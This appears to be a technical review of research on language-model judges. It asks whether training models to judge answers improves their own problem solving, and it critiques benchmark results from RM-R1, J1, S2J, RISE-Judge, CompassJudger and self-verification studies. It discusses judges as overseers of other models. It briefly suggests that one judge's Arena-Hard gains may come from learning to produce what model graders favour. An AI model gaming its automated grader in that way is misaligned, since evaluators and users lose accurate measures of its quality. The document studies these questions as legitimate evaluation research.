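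One reward model in the same tests doesn't fit the pattern. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which outputs only a score, got 62.3% on JudgeBench, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 40.9% as a prompted judge and GPT-4o got 56.6%. Nobody would expect the Skywork model to solve more of these problems than GPT-4o. The comparison favors the reward model, though, because a model that scores each answer separately gets half the pairs right by guessing, and the Skywork model got exactly 50% on the coding pairs.

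### Misjudging answers to problems a model can solve

Models with more parameters and better training data tend to do better at almost everything, so solving and judging could correlate across models even if judging made no use of solving. Comparing questions within one model removes that explanation. For each question, Sun and colleagues write s = 1 if the model solves it and j = 1 if the model judges the pair of answers correctly. The probability of a correct judgment given a correct solution is P(j = 1 | s = 1), and they call its complement, P(j = 0 | s = 1), the solve-to-judge gap.

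Suppose a model attempts 100 problems and solves 60. It correctly judges the pairs for 40 of those 60 problems, so P(j = 1 | s = 1) is 40/60, or 67%, and the gap is 33%. A model that always used its own solution to judge would get all 60 right. If the model also correctly judges 22 of the other 40 pairs, its overall judging accuracy is 62%.

The measured gaps ranged from 13.9% for the 32B version of RM-R1 to 37.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Guessing produces a gap of 50%, so 37.3% is poor. A judge would get about the same figure by recognising the better answer on a quarter of the problems it could solve and guessing on the rest. Some of the errors may be cases where the judge gave no verdict. For example, the 7B Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved 59.6% of the GPQA questions but judged only 46.1% of the pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing.

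The published figures can also be used to calculate how well a model judges problems it can't solve. On MATH, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged 66.3% of pairs correctly when it could solve the problem and about 68% when it couldn't, so being able to solve the problem made no visible difference. On MMLU-Pro, the figures were 66% and 57%.

An example in *S2J* shows how this happens. The point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point on y = f(x) and add its coordinates. When asked to solve the problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly derived f(8) = 2 and answered 10. When asked to judge, it didn't work the problem out first. It praised an answer that halved the x-coordinate to get (2, 2), then marked the correct answer wrong.

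When Sun and colleagues put the correct answer in the prompt, judging accuracy rose and the differences between models shrank. The 32B models all reached 93 to 97%, and the 7B models 83 to 92%. The researchers conclude that solving ability is the bottleneck for judging. The experiment shows that knowing the answer helps a judge, but a judge given the answer only has to compare final results, which even a weak model can do. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH pairs rose from 66.8% to 94.1%, yet it could already solve 66% of those problems on its own. Its lower accuracy without the answer was therefore due in large part to not routinely solving the problems when judging.

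Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, also found that better solvers were better judges. They had eleven judges, including Gemini and Mistral models, label single answers from 21 tasks as correct or incorrect. Every judge scored higher overall on questions it had answered correctly. Most judges were too generous, though, and labelled 11 to 22 percentage points more answers correct than were actually correct. The questions a judge can solve tend to be easy ones that other models also get right, so a judge that approves nearly everything will score well on them.

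To correct for this, Lin and colleagues used a partial correlation. For each question, G records whether the judge solves it, J whether its verdict is right, and A whether the answer under judgment is correct. The correlation between G and J with A held fixed is

r(G,J|A) = (r(G,J) − r(G,A) · r(J,A)) / √((1 − r(G,A)²)(1 − r(J,A)²))

If G and J correlate at 0.40, G and A at 0.40, and J and A at 0.60, the partial correlation between G and J, controlling for A, is 0.16 / 0.73, or about 0.22. In this example, nearly half of the apparent link between G and J comes from the answers being judged. In the real data, 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset had partial correlations below 0.3, and none exceeded 0.5.

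Lin and colleagues' results don't justify their inference that judging is largely independent of solving. The strongest models solved nearly every question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and two yes-or-no variables can't correlate strongly when one is almost always "yes". Verdicts that are correct by luck weaken the correlation too. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) reports a clear link when models must find the earliest wrong step in a worked solution, a task where luck helps less. Both models in that study did this more accurately on problems they had solved, in both mathematics datasets. This may be because easy problems are easier both to solve and to check, but the result makes complete independence unlikely.

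How much judging depends on solving also varies with the judge's instructions. When Lin and colleagues gave each judge its own earlier answer as a reference, the partial correlation rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 combinations exceeded 0.5. The method itself partly explains the rise, since a judge that compares answers with its own will be right mostly when its own is right. On MMLU-Pro, the method improved judging only for models that solved more than about half the questions. Weaker models marked down correct answers that disagreed with their own wrong ones.

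### What happened to solving when judging improved

Sun and colleagues tested twelve models, including RM-R1 and the models it started from, so their table allows a comparison that the RM-R1 paper left out. The table also includes RRM (Reward Reasoning Model), another judge trained with rewards for correct verdicts, and RISE-Judge and CompassJudger-2, which learned partly from stronger models. The figures are averages over MMLU-Pro, MATH and GPQA.

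| Starting model | Trained judge | Solving | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | RM-R1 | 69.6 → 70.2 | 64.2 → 69.2 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | RRM | 69.6 → 69.3 | 64.2 → 69.5 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 32B | RM-R1 | 81.5 → 80.8 | 79.4 → 81.6 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 32B | RRM | 81.5 → 83.7 | 79.4 → 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RISE-Judge | 50.3 → 47.1 | 60.0 → 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | CompassJudger-2 | 50.3 → 46.9 | 60.0 → 63.6 |
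| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RISE-Judge | 64.5 → 64.1 | 66.7 → 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | CompassJudger-2 | 64.5 → 67.0 | 66.7 → 67.1 |

All eight judges improved at judging, by 2.6 points on average. Five got slightly worse at solving, and the average change was −0.3 points. Solving accuracy barely changed in the RM-R1 rows, which are the most informative because these versions skipped the imitation stage and learned only from rewards for their verdicts.

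Each part of these tests has at most 512 questions, so a change of two or three points in an average could be noise. The best evidence for transfer is RRM's accuracy on MATH, which rose from 88.1% to 92.2% at 7B and from 91.2% to 97.3% at 32B. But the 7B version also lost almost six points on MMLU-Pro, and the 32B version of RM-R1, built on the same model as the larger RRM, fell to 87.5% on MATH. Without repeated runs or a control model trained to solve problems, it is hard to say whether learning to judge improved RRM's mathematics.

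Most of the 7B RM-R1's gain in judging appears to have come on problems it could solve. Before training, it could solve the problem but misjudged the answers in 19.6% of all cases, compared with 15.3% afterwards. That drop accounts for 4.3 of the 5.0 points it gained at judging.

Sun and colleagues designed a training method, Solve-to-Judge (S2J), to produce this kind of improvement. The judge must write its own solution before comparing the two answers. A correct verdict earns 0.5 and a correct solution earns another 0.5, so a correct verdict after a wrong solution gets only half the reward. For requests with no reference answer, such as creative writing, a separate scalar reward model scores the judge's own response and both candidates. The judge earns the extra 0.5 if its response scores above the midpoint between the two candidates' scores. If the scalar model ranks the candidates wrongly,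 the judge cannot earn the extra 0.5 for that pair.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on 20,000 pairs, using DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They also tried each half of the reward separately:

| Reward | PPE Correctness | PPE Preference | Solve-to-judge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.7 | 60.4 | 37.3 |
| Solution only | 53.4 | 52.5 | 44.5 |
| Verdict only | 62.5 | 62.7 | 30.4 |
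| Both (S2J) | 65.5 | 64.3 | 21.1 |

Rewarding only the solutions made the judge worse than it was before training. Practice at solving problems, even as part of judging, isn't enough to improve judging if the model isn't rewarded for using its solutions. This fits later experiments in which training on solving barely improved self-verification.

Sun and colleagues describe S2J as turning existing solving ability into judging ability, but they don't report the trained model's solving accuracy, so we don't know whether that ability changed. The gap between solving and judging would also shrink if training made the model fail on harder problems, because the problems it still solved would be easier to judge. Even a rise in solving accuracy wouldn't show transfer from judging, because S2J also rewards correct solutions. Measuring solving accuracy in the verdict-only run would be more useful.

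### General reasoning training compared with judge training

The J1 paper compares two ways of improving Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on 800,000 pieces of reasoning written by R1, a much larger DeepSeek model. This taught it to reason at length but not specifically to judge. Whitehouse and colleagues instead trained it on 22,000 judging pairs to make J1.

| Model | PPE Correctness | RM-Bench | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
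|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 65.7 | 69.5 | 85.4 | 48.6 |
| R1-distilled Llama | 71.1 | 80.8 | 86.9 | 46.0 |
| J1 | 72.9 | 82.7 | 93.3 | 60.0 |

General reasoning training achieved three quarters of J1's gain on PPE Correctness and most of its gain on RM-Bench, but no gain on JudgeBench. The JudgeBench score fell from 48.6 to 46.0, a difference of only about nine pairs, whereas J1 got 49 more pairs right than the distilled model. Much of that gap may arise because JudgeBench scores each pair in both orders, and J1 was trained on both orders while the distilled model wasn't. If so, better reasoning helps a judge find the right answer, and judge training also helps it keep that answer when the order changes.

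Whitehouse and colleagues don't report ordinary benchmark scores for any of the three models, so their tables can't show how much each kind of training improved solving. The Qwen models in *S2J* give a rough idea for distillation. At 32B, the R1-distilled model solved 81.5% of the questions and judged with 79.4% accuracy, compared with 64.5% and 66.7% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. At 7B, the distilled model was 19 points better at solving but only 4 points better at judging. These may not be exact before-and-after pairs, but they suggest that a large gain in solving can bring a much smaller gain in judging.

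### What dependence on solving says about transfer

Giving judges the correct answer improved their judging, and training them on general reasoning apparently did too. Both results concern how solving affects judging, whereas transfer is the effect of learning to judge on solving. Knowing French helps a person grade French essays, but they can also get better at grading by learning to apply the marking scheme consistently, without learning any more French.

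Training can also change how a model writes without much effect on how it judges. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) followed two 7B model families through post-training, the stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. The models' stories became more predictable, by 7 to 9% in one family and 24 to 25% in the other, as measured by how surprising each word was to a model from the other family. Yet the models' preference for predictable stories when judging barely changed. The study concerns taste rather than problem-solving, and training on writing rather than judging, but its results show why it is risky to infer one kind of change from the other.

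The solve-to-judge gap roughly limits how far judging can improve without better solving. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct misjudged about 18% of all pairs despite being able to solve the problem, so it could gain up to about 18 points at judging without solving anything new. The 32B R1-distilled Qwen model could gain up to about 12.5 points. On the full PPE Correctness benchmark, which covers more questions, J1's 8B and 70B Llama judges gained 4.5 and 7.2 points. Gains of that size don't require better solving. But once a judge is reliably right about the problems it can solve, it can improve further only by solving more problems or by getting better at spotting errors in solutions it couldn't have produced. Judge training that leaves solving unchanged today might therefore start to change it as judges approach that limit.

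## General benchmark scores reported for judge models

The J1 and RM-R1 papers don't report their judges' scores on general benchmarks. The RISE-Judge and CompassJudger papers report some, and they say that judge training makes a model better in general. The scores give little support for that claim, but they suggest that a judge can keep most of its other abilities when its training data include some ordinary chat. Both families of judges were trained mainly on written judgments, using SFT and DPO or similar methods, so the results may not apply to judges trained with reinforcement learning, such as J1.

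### RISE-Judge and the claim of a general gain

The claim that judging data can improve a model's reasoning and instruction-following began as a suggestion in the conclusion of *CompassJudger-1* (Cao, Lam and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that judging is one part of a model's general ability, but it gives no figures for the improvement. Its judges were Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, trained on about 900,000 examples so that they could also write critiques and do ordinary tasks.

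Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on their own judge, RISE-Judge, in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*. They started from Qwen2.5-32B-Base, a model trained to predict text but not yet trained to be an assistant. The first stage was SFT on 20,000 examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged pairs of answers step by step, in both orders, and the researchers kept its judgments as training examples only if it picked the better answer both times. The pairs came from public preference data and a set of mathematics solutions marked right or wrong. To keep the model from forgetting other skills, the researchers added general chat from their own private collection, at about one part chat to four parts judging data.

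The second stage was DPO on another 20,000 examples, drawn from the pairs that GPT-4o had got wrong or judged inconsistently. The model from the first stage wrote six judgments of each pair, and the researchers matched a judgment with the right verdict, j_c, with one that had the wrong verdict, j_r. Training then minimised

L = −log σ( β [ log(P(j_c)/P₀(j_c)) − log(P(j_r)/P₀(j_r)) ] ) − α log P(j_c)

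Here P is the probability under the model in training, P₀ is the probability under the first-stage model, and σ is the logistic function, with β = 0.1 and α = 0.2. At the start both ratios are 1, so the first term is log 2, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the right judgment and halves that of the wrong one, the first term falls to 0.626. The first term could also fall if both judgments became less likely, as long as the probability of the wrong one fell by a larger factor. The second term discourages this. As with GRPO, the whole judgment gets credit for its verdict, including any solution written along the way, so some transfer to solving is plausible.

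Yu and colleagues compared RISE-Judge with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's assistant version of the same base model, and two other judges, the 32B CompassJudger-1 and Skywork-Critic-70B, which is built on Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. MMLU, CMMLU and C-Eval test knowledge, the last two in Chinese. BBH tests hard reasoning, and GSM tests school mathematics. AlignBench (in Chinese) and MT-Bench are chat tests that GPT-4o graded from 0 to 10, and those grades are multiplied by ten in the averages.

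| Test | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RISE-Judge-32B | CompassJudger-1-32B | Skywork-Critic-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83.1 | 82.4 | 83.4 | 83.0 |
| CMMLU | 80.6 | 83.6 | 81.3 | 62.4 |
| C-Eval | 82.3 | 83.4 | 81.1 | 73.0 |
| BBH | 81.2 | 81.2 | 80.1 | 82.6 |
| GSM | 92.2 | 91.4 | 91.7 | 92.1 |
| AlignBench | 7.41 | 7.31 | 7.50 | 6.60 |
| MT-Bench | 8.82 | 8.89 | 8.63 | 8.55 |
| Average of all seven | 83.1 | 83.4 | 82.7 | 77.8 |
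| Average without the three Chinese tests | 86.2 | 86.0 | 85.4 | 85.8 |

(The last row is calculated from the others.)

Yu and colleagues conclude that a small amount of good judging data can significantly improve general ability, with gains similar to those from large-scale post-training. In the abstract of the version published in November 2025 at EMNLP, a language processing conference, they repeat that the method improves general capabilities.

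RISE-Judge's lead of 0.3 points comes entirely from the two Chinese knowledge tests. On the remaining five, it averages 83.4 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct averages 83.8. Most of the other differences are small enough to be noise. For example, the 0.8-point difference on GSM is about ten problems out of 1,300.

The gain on CMMLU is too large for that explanation, since three points on a test of about 11,500 questions is about 350 questions. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the judging instructions for variety and set the language to Chinese 60% of the time. Judging in Chinese may have made the model better at Chinese knowledge questions, but this is conjecture. The questions and answers inside those instructions came mostly from English datasets, the private chat data may have contained a lot of Chinese, and RISE-Judge did slightly worse than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on AlignBench, which is also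 in Chinese.

A bigger problem is that the table compares RISE-Judge with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct but omits the base model that both were trained from. Alibaba made the Instruct model by separate post-training. Models learn most of the knowledge that MMLU tests before post-training, so the base model may have scored nearly as high as both. In that case, neither kind of post-training added much on these tests, and we could learn very little about judging from RISE-Judge's parity with the Instruct model. Sun and colleagues' comparison of RISE-Judge with the Instruct models has the same weakness.

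Yu and colleagues also did not train a model on the general chat data alone. Such data can raise scores without any training in judging. In *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025), a study of how to teach models new facts, a Llama model trained only on OpenOrca, a public set of general instructions, improved at reasoning. The GPT-4o judgments may also have raised scores, because they contain step-by-step analysis by a stronger model.

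Yu and colleagues trained a model that could have avoided most of these problems. They gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct only the DPO stage, which contains no general chat, to see how much each stage contributed. Its RewardBench score rose from 87.0 to 91.8, close to the full RISE-Judge's 92.7. Testing that model on MMLU and GSM before and after training would have shown how judging data alone affects an assistant's general ability. They also trained versions with different amounts of SFT and DPO data, which could have shown whether general scores rise with more judging data. But to save money, they tested all of these models only on RewardBench.

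The other two judges in the table don't support the claim either. CompassJudger-1 averages slightly less than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and was trained on far more judging data than RISE-Judge. Skywork-Critic has a much lower average, almost entirely because of the Chinese tests. Its base model, Llama-3.1-70B, isn't in the table and may already have been weak in Chinese, so the low average may not be a result of judge training. On the other four tests, all four models average between 85.4 and 86.2.

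### A second test of RISE-Judge

These tests also leave out instruction-following and coding, and a model that already scores 92 on GSM has little room to improve. In *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) introduced their own judge and also tested RISE-Judge on six other benchmarks. Four have checkable answers: MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GPQA Diamond (the hardest part of GPQA), AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench. The other two are Arena-Hard and IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit.

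| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RISE-Judge-7B | CompassJudger-2-7B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RISE-Judge-32B | CompassJudger-2-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 55.4 | 51.6 | 52.6 | 68.9 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 34.9 | 32.3 | 39.4 | 42.9 | 42.9 | 50.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 16.7 | 6.7 | 16.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 12.6 | 12.6 | 14.4 | 30.5 | 27.5 | 25.2 |
| IFEval | 73.2 | 44.2 | 74.5 | 79.9 | 62.9 | 79.5 |
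| Arena-Hard | 47.9 | 36.0 | 53.5 | 70.2 | 61.5 | 83.3 |

RISE-Judge scored lower than Qwen2.5-Instruct in nine of twelve comparisons across the two model sizes and tied in the other three. Some of the losses are tiny, such as the ten-point gap on AIME, which amounts to three problems. But on IFEval it trailed by 29 points at 7B and 17 at 32B, which is hard to reconcile with a general improvement similar to that of large-scale post-training.

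RISE-Judge may have scored lower than the Instruct model because it never learned to follow such constraints, rather than because it forgot how. Alibaba's post-training taught the Instruct model to follow constraints like these, while RISE-Judge started from the base model and its training included only a few thousand examples of ordinary chat. So the IFEval scores show that judge training, at least in this recipe, is a poor substitute for assistant training.

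An example from Zhang and colleagues shows a related weakness in judging. A user asked for a poem about winter with exactly five words in every sentence and without the words "winter" or "snow". When RISE-Judge-7B critiqued a model's attempt, it suggested changing a line to "Snow blankets silent trees", which uses a banned word. It also praised the poem for keeping to five words per sentence, although four of the five sentences have only four. CompassJudger-2 made the same mistake about the word count, though Zhang and colleagues present its critique as the better one.

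Zhang and colleagues also tested Con-J, another 7B judge trained with DPO. It scored lower than RISE-Judge-7B on every test except IFEval, with 44.7 on MMLU-Pro and 23.5 on Arena-Hard. They list the model as Con-J-Qwen2-7B in their appendix, which suggests its developers built it on the older Qwen2. If so, its deficit against Qwen2.5 reflects the starting model more than the judge training.

### CompassJudger-2, a comparison with the actual starting model

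For CompassJudger-2, the table compares scores before and after training, because Zhang and colleagues started from the Qwen2.5-Instruct models. They trained on existing public judgments, preference pairs with new written judgments, synthetic judgments of knowledge questions and of chat style, and general instruction data from CompassJudger-1. They don't give the proportions. They considered public judgments from before October 2024 outdated, so they had the larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write new ones and kept only those that agreed with the human labels.

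The paper's subtitle promises "verifiable rewards", but the method is closer to SFT than to the reinforcement learning behind J1. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote eight judgments of each preference pair. The researchers discarded those with the wrong verdict and trained the smaller models to imitate the rest. For the single token that carries the verdict, they replaced ordinary imitation with a margin loss:

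max(0, γ − log P(right verdict) + log P(wrong verdict))

With γ = 10, the loss reaches zero only when the judge considers the right verdict about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as probable as the wrong one. If the judge gives the right verdict a probability of 90% and the wrong one 10%, the loss is still 7.8.

Zhang and colleagues derive this from the policy gradient, the formula behind GRPO and most other reinforcement learning for language models. They keep only the verdict token's contribution because, they argue, the reward depends only on the verdict. But the verdict depends on the reasoning before it, so the full gradient would also strengthen reasoning that led to a right verdict. Strengthening that reasoning is the part of J1's training most likely to improve problem solving. The CompassJudger-2 models learn their reasoning by imitating the 72B model, so any gain in problem solving may come from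 that larger model.

CompassJudger-2's average over four judging benchmarks rose from 57.3 to 72.1 at 7B and from 70.9 to 73.3 at 32B. The verdict loss accounts for about two points of the 7B gain. On the four general tests with checkable answers, the average rose by 0.9 points at 7B and 0.6 at 32B. The 7B model therefore improved much more than the 32B model at judging but only slightly more at solving problems, which is close to the separation of the two abilities that advocates of specialised overseers want.

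The individual results are more uneven than those averages suggest:

- **GPQA Diamond** rose at both sizes, by 9 questions and 15 questions out of 198.
- **LiveCodeBench** rose by 3 problems at 7B and fell by 9 at 32B. The percentages fit a set of 167 problems.
- **AIME** didn't change, at 2 problems out of 30 for the smaller model and 5 for the larger.
- **MMLU-Pro** fell by 2.9 points at 7B and rose by 0.3 at 32B.

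The MMLU-Pro loss at 7B is the most reliable of these results because it amounts to some 350 of the test's roughly 12,000 questions. The loss is a little surprising because the synthetic training data included judgments of answers to questions from MMLU, CMMLU and GSM8K, and Zhang and colleagues cite the MMLU-Pro paper for "MMLU". They don't say whether those questions came from the test sets, but any overlap should have raised the MMLU-Pro score. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern, with a loss at 7B and a gain at 32B.

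GPQA is the best candidate for transfer from judging to other tasks. Zhang and colleagues retrained the judge without the 72B model's filtered judgments and report that these judgments had helped on GPQA and Arena-Hard. The general instruction data stayed the same, so it can't explain the difference. The judge might have improved by practicing judging or by imitating a larger model's reasoning about hard questions. To separate the two, they could have trained the same model on the 72B model's own solutions to the same questions. Also, with 198 GPQA questions, gaps of 9 or 15 questions can easily arise by chance.

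The gains on Arena-Hard, 5.6 points at 7B and 13.2 at 32B, are larger than any of these. But a language model grades that test, and the judge was trained on many model-written explanations of why one response is better than another. It may therefore have learned to write responses that such graders score highly. That would be a kind of transfer, perhaps useful for a chat assistant, but it isn't evidence of better mathematics or coding.

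By Zhang and colleagues' four-test average, RISE-Judge was a better judge than Qwen2.5-Instruct by 4.3 points at 7B and 0.8 points at 32B, but it was no better on any of the general tests. These results count against their conclusion that judging and general ability are strongly correlated and could enhance each other.

### What mixing in general data does

CompassJudger-2 kept its starting model's IFEval score almost exactly at both sizes, even though narrow SFT often damages instruction-following. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports severe cases. After fine-tuning on nutrition data, Qwen3-8B acknowledged that a question wasn't about food 10.7% of the time, down from 99.6%. On problems that combine mathematics with extra constraints, such as writing only in lowercase, fine-tuning reduced a strict measure of instruction-following from 50.1% to 21.3%.

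Judge models can be damaged in the same way. Cao and colleagues varied the share of CompassJudger-1's training data that contained only verdicts, with no written reasoning. They tested each 7B version on RewardBench and on their own JudgerBench, part of which requires critiques and verdicts in particular formats.

| Share of bare-verdict data | RewardBench | JudgerBench |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 81.0 | 63.3 |
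| 50% | 82.3 | 66.5 |
| 66% | 83.1 | 69.7 |
| 75% | 83.3 | 61.2 |
| 83% | 83.4 | 43.8 |

RewardBench scores kept rising slightly while JudgerBench scores collapsed, so a developer who looked only at RewardBench would have chosen the worst of these models. Cao and colleagues attribute the collapse to outputs that had come to resemble a reward model's. Their example is an existing judge, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B, which was told to write its own chord progression in the Lydian mode, compare two answers with it, explain its reasoning and choose one of five graded verdicts. It output only "A", which was not one of the five options. GPT-4o followed all of the instructions.

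The usual remedy is to mix in general instruction data. CompassJudger-1's final recipe has one part critiques, three parts bare-verdict data (much of it with newly written critiques) and one part general data, which is the same four-to-one ratio that Yu and colleagues used. Cao and colleagues trained the 7B model with and without the general part:

| Test (scaled to 100) | Without general data | With general data |
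|---|---|---|
| Judging average | 69.3 | 69.7 |
| AlignBench | 59.0 | 62.4 |
| Arena-Hard | 48.7 | 56.2 |
| FoFo (following formats) | 75.0 | 74.0 |
| WildBench | −7.1 | 1.5 |

The general data raised the average of the four chat tests from 43.9 to 48.5. (The published averages, 49.0 and 52.8, appear to include the judging score as a fifth test.) The judging score rose by only 0.4 points, which is too little to support Cao and colleagues' claim that general data also improve judging. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues removed the general data from CompassJudger-2, its general ability suffered and its judging hardly changed.

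It is less clear why the mixture works. *Knowledge-Instruct* proposes that training on general and specialised data together acts as regularisation, with the general examples penalising changes that would spoil the model's other behaviour. A simpler possibility is that the general data teach chat skills directly. Cao and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it has no score for the starting model. The judge trained without general data may have lost chat ability that the other judge kept, or the judge trained with general data may have gained some. The experiment also didn't test knowledge, mathematics or coding, where protection may be weaker. *Knowledge-Instruct* found slight losses on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, with every method it compared, and CompassJudger-2-7B's score on MMLU-Pro fell despite its general data.

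Judging barely depended on the general data, so a developer building an overseer can include that data to get a judge that also chats and follows instructions, or leave it out to get one that judges about as well but does less. A developer who leaves it out would need to check that the judge can still follow unfamiliar judging instructions, since Skywork-Critic couldn't. The trade-off may differ for judges trained with reinforcement learning on their own outputs, which may forget less than SFT models do. The RM-R1 models that learned only from rewards for their verdicts stayed within a point of their starting models' problem-solving scores.

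## Experiments that reward only correct verdicts on the model's own answers

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model with rewards for correct solutions and another with rewards only for correct verdicts on its own solutions. The two copies then did about equally well on mathematics tests. Nobody compared RM-R1 with a copy trained to solve the same problems. (The Chen and colleagues who built RM-R1 are a different group.)

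The researchers conclude that learning to verify makes a model better at solving. But they left the starting models out of their main results, so it's unclear whether the verdict-trained copies improved or the solving-trained copies did badly. Scores from other papers suggest some of both.

### How the verdict-only training works

The starting models were Qwen2.5-Instruct with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the problems came from DAPO-Math-17K, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems with known answers. Training lasted 1,000 steps. In each step:

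1. The model attempts 128 problems eight times each, which gives 1,024 solutions.
2. A rule compares each final answer with the reference answer and labels the solution correct or incorrect.
3. The program discards solutions that are malformed, too long or lack a single final answer, along with every problem the model failed all eight times. From the rest it picks 128 solutions to varied problems, half of them correct and half incorrect.
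4. The model judges each of the 128 solutions eight times. A verdict that matches the label earns a reward, and GRPO updates the model on these judgments alone.

In the first step, the model writes solutions only so that it can judge them, and it gets no reward for correct ones. The solutions change as the model changes, so it always judges its current mistakes, whereas J1 learned from a fixed set of pairs. The solving-trained control used the same problems, algorithm, batch size and number of steps, but rewarded correct solutions instead of correct verdicts. The verdict run generated about twice as many outputs per step because it wrote both solutions and judgments.

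The equal split between correct and incorrect solutions keeps the model from raising its reward simply by favouring one verdict. If 90% of the solutions were wrong, as they might be for a small model on hard problems, a model that always answered "incorrect" would be right nine times out of ten. With an equal split, it would be right only half the time.

The paper's notation leaves unclear how much of the solution the judge sees, which matters a great deal. The paper separates a reasoning trace, z, from a final prediction, y, and gives the judge the problem and y, but elsewhere it calls y a "solution", which could include the reasoning. If the judge sees only a final answer, such as "47", it can't look for a faulty step and has to solve the problem again. Rewarding correct verdicts would then come close to rewarding correct solutions.

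Even in that case the two rewards would differ. Suppose the correct answer is 47. When the judge sees "47", it has to reach 47 itself to be confident in saying "correct". But when it sees "53", it earns the reward for saying "incorrect" whether it has worked out 47, 50 or any other number except 53. So about half of the training examples would reward solving the problem correctly, and the rest would reward reaching almost any answer. If the judge sees the full working, it can also earn the reward by finding an error without solving the problem. Evidence of transfer would be more surprising in that version, and more relevant to judges like J1.

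### Verdict training against solving training

Chen and colleagues tested the models on six sets of mathematics problems: MATH500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 (from an easier contest that leads to AIME), OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) and Minerva (university-level science and mathematics). Each model attempted every problem 16 times. The table gives average accuracy over the six sets and average solution length in tokens.

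| Starting model | Accuracy, solving-trained | Accuracy, verdict-trained | Tokens, solving-trained | Tokens, verdict-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 20.2 | 21.7 | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 28.5 | 29.5 | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.9 | 38.4 | 4,458 | 1,152 |

The verdict-trained models came this close without ever being rewarded for solving a problem. At 1.5B, verdict training was ahead on all six tests. At 7B, the differences on individual tests were larger than the difference in averages. The verdict-trained model was behind by 5.6 points on AMC (59.7 against 65.3) and 6.4 on AIME 2025 (11.7 against 18.1). It was ahead by 3.8 points on MATH500, 3.1 on AIME 2024 and 2.0 on OlympiadBench, and level on Minerva.

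These averages also give a 30-problem AIME the same weight as the 500 problems of MATH500. Counting every problem equally would put the verdict-trained model ahead at all three sizes, by roughly one to four points. Most of that lead comes from MATH500 and OlympiadBench. The 7B control wrote far longer solutions on the contests and scored higher than the verdict-trained model on two of the three.

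Chen and colleagues also claim, based on the difference in length, that verdict training makes reasoning more efficient. At 7B, the verdict-trained model used about a quarter as many tokens as the control. They attribute this to better self-checking, where the model identifies when a solution needs another check and stops making pointless ones.

A simpler explanation is that solving training made the control's solutions much longer. In *VeriThinker*, a study of shortening models' reasoning, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used 635 tokens per problem on MATH500. The model used 783 after verdict training and 2,437 after solving training. The prompts may differ between the two papers, but verdict training seems to have left solution length roughly unchanged or slightly increased it.

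Long solutions may also have lowered the control's accuracy. All models had a limit of 10,240 tokens, and the 7B control averaged 7,053 on AIME 2024, so many of its attempts probably came close to the limit or hit it. The same could have happened on MATH500, where the control averaged 2,437 tokens. For example, if most of its solutions there took about 1,000 tokens and the rest ran to the limit, about one in six was cut off before it reached an answer. The actual share can't be calculated from the average alone, but any points the control lost this way would make it easier to beat.

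### What the starting models could already do

Chen and colleagues do report scores for the untrained 1.5B model in a separate experiment on voting. Each model answered every problem 32 times, and its most common answer to each problem counted as its final answer.

| Test | Untrained | Solving-trained | Verdict-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 52.2 | 54.2 | 55.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 22.4 | 23.4 | 25.8 |
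| Minerva | 14.3 | 15.8 | 16.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 3.3 |

Verdict training raised the score on three tests, by 1.9 to 3.4 points, and left the fourth unchanged. Averaged over the four tests, it added 2.1 points, while solving training added 0.3. This is evidence of transfer, since the comparison uses one set of problems and one procedure, but it is modest. The MATH500 gain is 15 problems out of 500, and the differences in the AIME 2025 column come from a single problem.

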